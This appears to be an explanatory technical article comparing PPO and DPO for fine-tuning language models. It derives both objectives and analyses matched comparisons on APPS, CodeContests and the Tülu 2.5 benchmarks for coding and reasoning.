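# Does tuned PPO outperform DPO on code and reasoning? The evidence from matched comparisons

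## What are PPO and DPO, and what does a matched comparison hold fixed?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements of its answers. Both start from a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers. The judgements are usually preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. With PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a score for each. DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs, without generating new answers or scoring them separately.

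Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general method for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning from human judgements then became a standard way to finish training a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how InstructGPT's developers collected human comparisons between model outputs and used them as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3. DPO followed in 2023 as an attempt to reach the same goal without reinforcement learning.

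### The shared objective

That goal has a formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ the reward for that answer. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is called the policy in reinforcement learning and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model.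 The weight β controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: a learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the model may produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

### PPO step by step

Before PPO can start, something has to supply $r$. The usual source is a reward model, a language model whose output layer developers replace with one that gives a single number. They fit it to the preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

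$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the implied probability of that preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability or the loss, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact. Programs do not need a reward model, because one can run the code on test cases and use the outcome as the score (a test-based reward).

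Training then repeats a loop in which the model receives a batch of prompts, generates answers, and gets a score for each. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how each answer's single score becomes a signal for every token (word fragment) in it. The score is assigned to the last token, and every token also receives its own share of the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates the remaining reward from the prompt and the partial answer. A token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this estimate. If the value model predicted 0.5 at a token and the reward that followed was 0.8, the advantage is +0.3, and the update should make that token more likely.

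How much more likely is what the word "proximal" refers to. Schulman and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time and a positive advantage earns nothing more once it passes 0.12. A token with a negative advantage brings no further gain below 0.08. Clipping matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

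The denominator of $\rho_t$ uses a recent snapshot of the model in training, which is easy to confuse with the reference model. The snapshot changes with every batch, whereas the same reference model anchors the KL penalty throughout the run. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the snapshot, but Ivison and colleagues write the ratio with the reference model in their appendix.

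### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the shared objective has an exact solution, and they worked backwards from it in three steps.

For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

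The proof rewrites the objective as a distance between $\pi_\theta$ and this $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi_\theta$. The distance is zero only when the two are equal. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer and takes far too much computation, so the formula is of little direct use.

Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

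$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Finally, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

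again averaged over the pairs. What remains is ordinary supervised training on a classification problem.

In an invented example of the DPO loss, the prompt asks whether 91 is prime. The preferred answer is that it is 7 times 13, and the rejected answer is yes. β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −12 and −10, so it favours the wrong one. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Later in training, its log-probabilities are −9 and −17. The log-ratios are now +3 and −7, their difference times β is 1, and the loss has fallen to 0.31, the same as for the reward model that scored two answers one point apart. The update from this pair also weakens, because its weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.27 as the model learns to rank the answers correctly.

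Suppose instead that training led to log-probabilities of −14 for the preferred answer and −22 for the rejected one. The log-ratios are then −2 and −12. The loss depends only on their difference, which is again 10, so it is again 0.31, even though the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely than at the start. The probability that both answers lose must go to other answers, and the pair gives no information about those.

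### Fixed data and fresh samples

The two procedures therefore differ in what the model trains on. PPO uses on-policy data, answers that the model generates as it trains. If the model picks up a bad habit halfway through, the habit appears in the next batch and the reward model scores it. Because the reward model does the scoring, PPO can also train on prompts without labelled answers. Standard DPO uses offline data, collected before training began. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes the answers in the pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from other models.

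DPO can also train on the model's own answers instead of an offline dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also studies iterative DPO (DPO-Iter), in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a set of test cases labels them as better and worse, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The cycle can be repeated, with the latest model as the new reference model. The answers stay fixed within a round, whereas PPO generates new ones for each batch.

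### Counting solved problems

For programming tasks the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ generated programs solves, where solving means passing every test. Drawing just $k$ programs gives a noisy figure, so evaluators generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ would include a correct program. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the standard formula:

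$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If 3 of 10 programs for a problem are correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Estimating pass@5 by raising the failure rate to the fifth power gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%; *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value. If a second problem has no correct program among its ten, its pass@5 is 0, and the average pass@5 over the two problems is 46%.

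Competitive programming has a second measure, 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for a problem, the evaluator runs them all on the public tests in the problem description, and 10 of those that pass are run on the hidden tests. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 programs are correct and 30 wrong ones also pass the public tests. Ten programs drawn at random from all 1,000 would include a correct one about 10% of the time, while ten drawn from the 40 that passed would include one about 96% of the time. A model that rarely produces a correct program can therefore do well on 10@1k, so a 10@1k score is a poor guide to pass@10.

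### What a comparison can match

A comparison of PPO and DPO would ideally change only the method and keep the starting model, the labelled data, the feedback, the tuning effort and the compute equal.

Matching the starting models is easy, because both methods can start from copies of the same SFT model. Matching the labelled data is nearly as easy. Ivison and colleagues train DPO on a set of preference pairs, fit the reward model to the same pairs, and use the prompts from those pairs for PPO, so both methods use the same labels.

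Even when PPO and DPO start from the same preference labels, they get different feedback. DPO gets one verdict per pair of answers, while PPO gets a score, derived from those labels, for every answer the model writes, including answers the labellers never saw. The feedback also differs when both methods use the same test cases. PPO can learn from a single program that fails its tests, but DPO needs a passing and a failing program for the same problem, and on a hard problem the model may not write a passing one.

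Tuning effort has no standard measure. DPO has few settings, mainly β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. PPO adds the clipping range, the sampling temperature, the number of new answers per batch and the settings for training the value model. The same number of trial runs would therefore explore DPO's settings far more thoroughly than PPO's. Researchers who want to defend one method will also spend more time tuning it.

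PPO uses more compute than DPO because it needs a reward model, a value model and a great deal of text generation. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the main training stage took about three days for PPO and nine hours for DPO. Training DPO for longer on the same pairs would not make up for the new answers that PPO generates, and adding more labelled pairs would mean the two methods no longer had equal data.

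A comparison is matched when both methods start from the same model and use the same labelled data or the same source of feedback. A developer can use it to learn which method gets better results from a given model and set of labels, but not which gets better results from a given budget.

### The puzzle of early 2024

Xu and colleagues observed that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while strong results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct were among the well-regarded open models trained with DPO. These successes don't show which algorithm is better, because the products and the open models also differed in data and resources. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods directly on summaries of Reddit posts, using models tuned from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to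 the human-written references 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. For dialogue, the only PPO model they had was a publicly available one that never outperformed an untuned base model, so they used a proxy for PPO instead. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, but not on code or mathematics.

Two studies from 2024 made matched comparisons of PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, compared PPO with DPO and iterative DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming, using models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. In the programming experiments, test cases provided both the rewards for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO.

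Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, separately with PPO and DPO on five preference datasets. For PPO, learned reward models scored the model's responses during training. The researchers tested the resulting models, released as the Tülu 2.5 suite, on eleven benchmarks that include grade-school mathematics, general reasoning and short coding problems.

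## How large was PPO's advantage on competitive programming?

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama, Meta's family of open models for code, at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and tested it on two collections of contest problems, APPS and CodeContests. The 34B model solved about 21.5% of the APPS test problems within five attempts when trained with PPO, and about 13.2% when trained with DPO-Iter. On CodeContests, the 10@1k scores were 22.4% for PPO, 3.2% for DPO-Iter and 0% for standard DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. These scores date from 2024. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) has since reported a system that scored 535.4 of 600 points on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the top human scored 498.27.

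### How the models trained on APPS

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 10,000 problems, at three difficulty levels, from coding websites such as Codeforces and Kattis. The model reads a description averaging 293 words and must write a Python program that passes the problem's test cases. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, need no complicated algorithm. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

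The test set holds 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. Subtracting these from the totals for the whole collection leaves 2,639, 2,000 and 361 for training. Competition problems make up a fifth of the test set but only 7% of the training set, so a model has to learn much of how to solve them from easier problems.

In PPO training, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so a program that failed one test in twenty received the same reward as one that did not run. Using 10 instead of 1 changes only the relative weight of the KL penalty. Maximising ten times the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence is the same as maximising the pass rate minus β/10 times the divergence, so β values from these runs cannot be compared directly with those from runs on a different reward scale.

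APPS includes more than 230,000 correct human solutions, which are enough for SFT but supply only the preferred answer in a preference pair. Xu and colleagues therefore compare PPO with DPO-Iter in their main APPS results. To build the pairs, they had the model write five programs per prompt, and they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer when none of the five was correct.

Hard problems probably triggered this fallback often. The 34B model trained with DPO-Iter solved 9.3% of the interview problems and 3.7% of the competition problems in the test set within five attempts, so all five attempts at problems like these usually fail. The model probably did better on the training problems, since it had already been trained on solutions to them during SFT. Even so, many pairs for hard problems would have combined a preferred human program with a rejected one from the model. Only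 the rejected program in such a pair is on-policy, and the model learns to prefer a program it might never have written.

PPO had no such fallback. When every program for a problem scores 0, PPO can make those failures less likely but has no successful program to reinforce. This favoured DPO-Iter, although PPO trained for longer, with 16 epochs against one for DPO.

### The gap at each level of difficulty

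The scores for the 34B model are pass@5. The bottom row weights each level by its number of test problems.

| APPS level | Test problems | DPO-Iter | PPO | Gap in points | PPO divided by DPO-Iter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | 34.2% | 44.4% | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Interview | 3,000 | 9.3% | 18.0% | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Competition | 1,000 | 3.7% | 9.1% | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| All, weighted | 5,000 | 13.2% | 21.5% | 8.3 | 1.6 |

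PPO solved about 1,075 problems and DPO-Iter about 658. Interview problems account for 261 of the 417-problem difference, largely because the test set has three times as many interview problems as problems at either other level.

The choice of test problems cannot explain a gap this large. At competition level, where the gap in points is smallest, PPO solved 91 problems and DPO-Iter 37. Even if the two models had solved no problems in common, two equally good methods would split 128 successes that unevenly only a few times in a million. This calculation does not account for luck in training, since a second run from a different random seed would give somewhat different scores for both methods.

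PPO's advantage shrinks on harder problems when measured in percentage points, from 10.2 on introductory problems to 8.7 on interview problems and 5.4 on competition problems. Measured as a ratio, it grows from 1.3 to 1.9 to 2.5.

Pass@5 can produce this pattern even when a method improves the model equally at every difficulty level. Suppose PPO doubled the chance that any single attempt succeeds. On an easy problem, where that chance goes from 30% to 60%, pass@5 rises from 83% to 99%, a gain of 16 points and a ratio of 1.2. On a hard problem, where the chance goes from 1% to 2%, pass@5 rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, which is less than 5 points but almost double. The APPS figures average over problems of very mixed difficulty, so we cannot calculate the single-attempt improvement at each level from them, but they are compatible with PPO having no special strength on hard problems. For a developer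 who wants to know how many more problems the model will solve, the gain in points is the relevant figure.

### Smaller models, smaller gains

On APPS, the gap was much narrower at 13B. Xu and colleagues report an average pass@5 of 15.1% for PPO, and for DPO either 12.8% or 12.0%, depending on the table. PPO therefore led by 2.3 to 3.1 points, compared with 8.3 at 34B. Moving from 13B to 34B added 6.4 points to PPO's average but only about one point, or less, to DPO's. The smaller gap matters when comparing these results with those of Ivison and colleagues, who also used a 13B model, Tülu 2.

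At 7B, PPO did not beat the SFT model it started from. This qualifies the claim by Xu and colleagues, in their abstract, that PPO "is able to surpass other alignment methods in all cases". The wording is defensible if SFT does not count as an alignment method, but a developer who ran PPO on a 7B model would still not have improved its score on this benchmark.

One possible reason is that PPO's reward differs from the benchmark's measure of success. With a reward of 10 or 0, the average reward is ten times the chance that a single program is correct, so PPO optimises pass@1, not pass@5. Pass@1 can rise while pass@5 falls. If a model solves each of two problems on 20% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 67%. If training then raises the first problem's success rate to 60% and drops the second's to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@5 falls to 49%. It is unclear whether something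 like this happened to the 7B model, and the mismatch evidently did not stop the 34B model from improving. With only three model sizes, it is also hard to tell whether PPO needs a model above some minimum ability or whether its settings suited the larger models better.

### How reliable the APPS scores are

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined programs that one of their models had written for 50 APPS problems, one per problem. All the programs had passed the tests, but 60% were incorrect. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the false-positive rate at under 1%, even for problems with only two tests.

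The figures seem to conflict because they have different denominators. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 programs by GPT-Neo 2.7B, an early open model, that had passed both tests of a two-test problem, and 8 (67%) were wrong. That share is close to what Li and colleagues found. But Hendrycks and colleagues reported the 8 as a share of the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved, and this rate is low mainly because GPT-Neo rarely passed the tests at all. The share of passing programs that are wrong is more useful for interpreting a pass@5 score, though it should be lower after five attempts than after the 10,000 per problem that Li and colleagues allowed, since more attempts mean more lucky passes.

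Competition problems are probably the worst affected. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the test set includes problems with only two tests mainly because competition problems were scarce. If such a problem has a yes-or-no answer, a program that guesses at random has a one in four chance of passing both tests. With five such programs, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. The results of Li and colleagues may reflect this. Their 1B model solved 7.1% of the competition problems within five attempts but only 5.2% of the interview problems, which are meant to be easier.

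Wrong solutions that happened to pass the tests could distort the competition ratio of 2.5 in either direction. If 20 of PPO's 91 solutions and 20 of DPO-Iter's 37 were wrong, the ratio of correct solutions would be 4.2. If nearly all the wrong solutions were PPO's, the ratio would be below 2.5. A few dozen errors would affect the interview result less, because the counts there are larger, at 540 solved problems against 279.

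The feedback during training was weaker still. APPS has 131,777 tests in total and an average of 21.2 for each problem in the test set, which leaves only about five for each training problem. A program with an undetected bug could earn the full reward of 10 in PPO or become the preferred answer in a DPO-Iter pair. Because both methods had this weakness, it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the direction of the gap.

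### DPO's zero on CodeContests

Li and colleagues built CodeContests partly to avoid weak tests. They generated extra tests by altering existing inputs, which brought the average to about 200 per problem. When they checked 50 passing programs, only 4% were incorrect. Another 42% were correct but too slow, so contest judges would have rejected them too. The test set has 165 problems, all from Codeforces, and is much smaller than that of APPS.

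CodeContests includes both correct and incorrect programs that people submitted to contests. Xu and colleagues could therefore draw fixed preference pairs for standard DPO from the dataset, with a correct submission as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. A training problem has on average about 132 correct and 149 incorrect submissions in Python alone, and a problem with those numbers would allow almost 20,000 different pairs.

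The 34B model produced the following 10@1k scores on the test set. The last column converts each percentage into an approximate number of problems.

| Method or system | 10@1k | Problems solved, of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 25 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0 |
| DPO-Iter | 3.2% | 5 |
| PPO | 22.4% | 37 |
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 16.4% | 27 |

Standard DPO turned an SFT model that solved about 25 problems into one that solved none, even with 1,000 programs per problem to choose from. Xu and colleagues describe the resulting model's output as "meaningless code snippets". The DPO loss allows this because it can keep falling while correct programs become less likely.

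Models could learn from the correct and incorrect human submissions when trained in other ways. Li and colleagues labelled each submission as correct or incorrect in the prompt and also trained a 1B model to predict that label, which raised its 10@1k score on their validation set from 6.8% to 10.6%. In the same set of experiments, a 1B model that had seen no code or text before its training on CodeContests reached 4.5% on the validation problems, more than Code Llama 34B managed on the test problems after DPO-Iter.

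PPO scored 19.2 points higher than DPO-Iter, mostly because DPO-Iter made the model worse. PPO gained 7.2 points over the SFT model, while DPO-Iter lost 12.0. A developer who saw DPO-Iter's score would have kept the SFT model, so PPO's practical benefit over the best available alternative was 7.2 points.

PPO's gain over SFT is less certain than its lead over DPO-Iter. The gain is about 12 problems, and its statistical strength depends on how many of the same problems the two models solved. On a simple sign test, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 2,000 if PPO solved everything that SFT did and 12 more, but about one time in eight if PPO solved 32 problems that SFT missed and missed 20 that SFT solved. The lead over DPO-Iter is unlikely to be due to chance even under the least favourable assumption, that the two models solved none of the same problems.

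Xu and colleagues conclude in their slides for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning that DPO "usually fails to tackle hard tasks like code generation". The CodeContests scores fit this conclusion, but it is too strong for APPS, where the DPO-Iter model solved more than a third of the introductory problems and, at 13B, DPO came within about three points of PPO.

### The comparison with AlphaCode

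The slides also present PPO's 22.4% as a new state of the art, ahead of the 16.4% that Li and colleagues reached with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming. This comparison is not matched, so the six-point difference does not measure the effect of PPO.

AlphaCode had a different base model, a 41B network that Li and colleagues trained on code from GitHub. They stopped training early for lack of resources and report that the model was undertrained relative to their smaller ones. They then fine-tuned it on CodeContests with GOLD, a method that reinforces the tokens to which the model already gives a high probability and largely ignores the rest. GOLD is a form of offline reinforcement learning, so both systems used reinforcement learning. The systems also differed in programming language, since AlphaCode wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++.

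AlphaCode also selected its submissions differently. The 16.4% figure includes clustering, in which AlphaCode runs the programs that passed the public tests on additional inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and submits one from each of the largest groups. Without clustering, the 41B model scored 15.6%. Code Llama scored 15.2% after SFT alone, so Xu and colleagues started from a model about as good as AlphaCode without clustering. PPO's contribution is the rise from 15.2% to 22.4% on the same base model.

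Code Llama, unlike AlphaCode, may also have trained on some of the test problems. To keep AlphaCode from memorising the answers, Li and colleagues split their data by date: all the training material was public by mid-July 2021, and the test problems appeared after 21 September of that year. Code Llama came out in 2023, when the problems and many solutions had been online for more than a year. Any exposure to them would help Code Llama against AlphaCode, but the SFT, DPO and PPO models would all share it.

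The state-of-the-art claim also applies only to a budget of 1,000 programs per problem. AlphaCode with clustering solved 25.4% of the test problems when it chose its ten submissions from 10,000 programs, and 29.6% when it chose from 100,000. Li and colleagues found that the solve rate rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. On that basis, AlphaCode would have needed about 4,600 programs per problem to match the 22.4% that the PPO model reached with 1,000.

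## How large was it on math, reasoning and coding in the Tülu 2.5 experiments?

PPO's lead over DPO was much smaller in the Tülu 2.5 experiments than in competitive programming. Averaged over five preference datasets, PPO-trained models scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, a category that includes math, and 2.9 points higher in coding. Across all eleven benchmarks, their average lead was 0.7 points. Most of the reasoning lead and almost half of the coding lead came from one dataset, Nectar.

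### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues started every run from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO, and the PPO run used a 13B reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The reward for code was therefore an estimate of how much a judge would like it, not the result of running it on test cases.

Two of the datasets contain human judgements. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena 2023 contains votes by volunteers who compared answers from two chatbots. StackExchange takes its pairs from votes on a network of question-and-answer sites. Nectar and UltraFeedback are synthetic, with judgements made by language models. Chatbot Arena has only 20,465 pairs and UltraFeedback has 60,908. Ivison and colleagues cut the other three datasets, which were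 larger, to the size of UltraFeedback.

They chose these five after training DPO on fourteen datasets. From each kind of source (web, human and synthetic) they took the dataset with the best overall DPO score. They then added Nectar, which came second overall, and Chatbot Arena as another human source. Selecting datasets mainly by how well DPO did on them should, if anything, favour DPO.

The eleven benchmarks fall into six categories: reasoning, coding, factuality, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The reasoning benchmarks are GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and Big-Bench Hard, which has tasks that earlier language models did poorly on, such as working out the order of objects from a list of clues. The coding benchmarks are HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which the model writes short Python functions from a description. The plus signs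 mark versions with many more tests than the originals.

The coding measure is pass@10, which, like pass@5 on APPS, can fall even when single attempts improve.

Each category's score is the average of its benchmark scores. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so reasoning and coding together make up a third of it.

### The scores on each dataset

The SFT model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on coding before any preference training. The gaps below are PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

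| Dataset | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Gap | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Gap | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 46.4 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | −1.0 | 45.9 | 46.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | +1.0 | 44.2 | 45.9 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | +5.4 | 39.0 | 45.6 | +6.6 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | +1.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
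| Mean | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 | +0.7 |

PPO led in coding on all five datasets. In reasoning it led on three, tied on StackExchange and fell behind on Chatbot Arena.

PPO's leads of 1.3 points in reasoning and 2.9 in coding account for all of its overall lead. Averaged over the six categories, they contribute about 0.7 points. The other four categories almost cancel out, because PPO's loss in truthfulness is about as large as its gain in safety.

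Ivison and colleagues describe PPO's average improvement as statistically significant, with p below 0.05 in a paired t-test. A paired t-test on the five overall gaps does give a p-value of about 0.04, so gaps at least this consistent would appear about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good on average. The same test gives just over 0.05 for the coding gaps and about 0.30 for the reasoning gaps. Five datasets with one run each are a small sample, and for reasoning they don't show whether PPO has any general lead.

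### How much depends on Nectar

Without Nectar, the mean coding gap falls from 2.9 points to 2.0, and the mean reasoning gap falls from 1.3 to about 0.3. PPO still leads in coding on each of the remaining datasets.

Nectar's large gaps are largely due to one poor DPO run. In their earlier comparison of fourteen datasets, Ivison and colleagues had also trained DPO on the full Nectar dataset of 180,099 examples. That model scored 47.8 in reasoning and 43.2 in coding, while the one trained on the smaller sample scored 45.8 and 39.0. PPO's lead over the full-data model would be 3.4 points in reasoning and 2.4 in coding. This comparison is not matched, because DPO would have about three times as many labelled pairs, but it shows that the 6.6-point coding gap is not a stable property of the dataset.

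More data did not always help DPO. On StackExchange, its coding score was 42.4 with 60,908 pairs and 39.6 with 500,000. With single runs, it is hard to separate the effect of dataset size from chance, but changes of three or four points between two DPO runs on the same source are as large as the average coding gap between PPO and DPO.

### Gains and losses against the starting model

The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding. On average, PPO raised that score by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6. More than half of the 2.9-point gap therefore comes from DPO making the model worse, as it did to a greater degree on CodeContests.

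Nectar affects this breakdown too. On the other four datasets, PPO gained 1.5 points and DPO lost only 0.5. Training with DPO on StackExchange or HH-RLHF lowered the coding score, while training on Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback raised it slightly.

In the longer list of DPO runs, too, the effect on coding depended heavily on the dataset. DPO raised the coding score above the SFT model's with seven of the fourteen datasets and lowered it with the other seven. The largest gain was 1.5 points, while the largest loss was 7.4 points, with the 2024 edition of Chatbot Arena. DPO's best coding score was 46.6, with PRM800k, a small dataset of judgements on mathematical solutions. PPO reached 47.7 with UltraFeedback.

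PPO's coding scores varied much less than DPO's across the five datasets, ranging from 45.6 to 47.7, while DPO's ranged from 39.0 to 45.9. For coding, PPO was therefore the less risky choice for a developer with preference data of unknown quality.

In reasoning, both methods improved on the SFT model on average, DPO by 0.7 points and PPO by 2.0.

On coding, PPO scores an average of 1.0 point higher than whichever of DPO and the SFT model did better on each dataset. But keeping the SFT model means forgoing the gains from preference training, most of which came in other categories, such as instruction following.

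The UltraFeedback row is probably the most useful in the table for practical purposes. Both methods got their best overall score from this dataset, so a developer using either would have picked it. Neither method damaged reasoning or coding there, and PPO led by 1.1 points in reasoning and 1.8 in coding.

### Where the "2.5% in math" comes from

The abstract gives PPO's advantage as "up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains". The 1.2 is the overall gap on UltraFeedback, where PPO scored 62.2 and DPO scored 61.0. The 2.5 does not appear among the reasoning gaps because the reasoning score averages GSM8K, a math benchmark, with Big-Bench Hard.

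The 2.5-point lead evidently refers to GSM8K alone. A chart at the start of the paper shows GSM8K accuracy for the SFT model, the DPO runs and the PPO runs. With the 13B reward model and UltraFeedback, PPO solved 53.0% of the problems, so a 2.5-point lead puts DPO at 50.5%. The SFT model solved 46.0%, which means DPO improved on it by 4.5 points and PPO by 7.

These figures also imply that PPO had no lead on Big-Bench Hard, the other half of the reasoning category. Given category averages of 50.9 for DPO and 52.0 for PPO, their Big-Bench Hard scores must have been about 51.3 and 51.0, respectively.

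The abstract's "up to" 2.5 points in math more likely describes the gain on the best dataset, and it is misleading if readers take it to mean the largest math gap on any dataset. On Nectar, PPO led by an average of 5.4 points over the two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard. If its GSM8K lead there was 2.5 points or less, its Big-Bench Hard lead must have been at least 8.3.

A 2.5-point difference on GSM8K is also very little evidence that PPO is better. Ivison and colleagues' GSM8K scores are all whole or half percentages, which is what a sample of 200 questions would produce. If so, PPO solved five more questions than DPO. For example, PPO might have solved 25 questions that DPO missed, and DPO 20 that PPO missed. Two equally good models would split those 45 questions at least that unevenly more than half the time.

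### Larger reward models and different prompts

PPO has components that DPO lacks, such as a separate reward model, and a developer can improve them separately. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one while still training a 13B policy model. They also trained reward models of both sizes on a mixture of six datasets, including PRM800k for math.

These runs go beyond the matched comparison. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model is trained on the same preference labels as DPO, but it is built on a much larger pretrained model. Using the mixture also adds labels that DPO did not have.

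Before running PPO, the researchers tested each reward model directly. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the SFT model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and measured how much this best-of-16 selection improved benchmark scores. They also used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks better answers above worse ones. The last three columns give the results after PPO with UltraFeedback prompts.

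| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | Coding after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |

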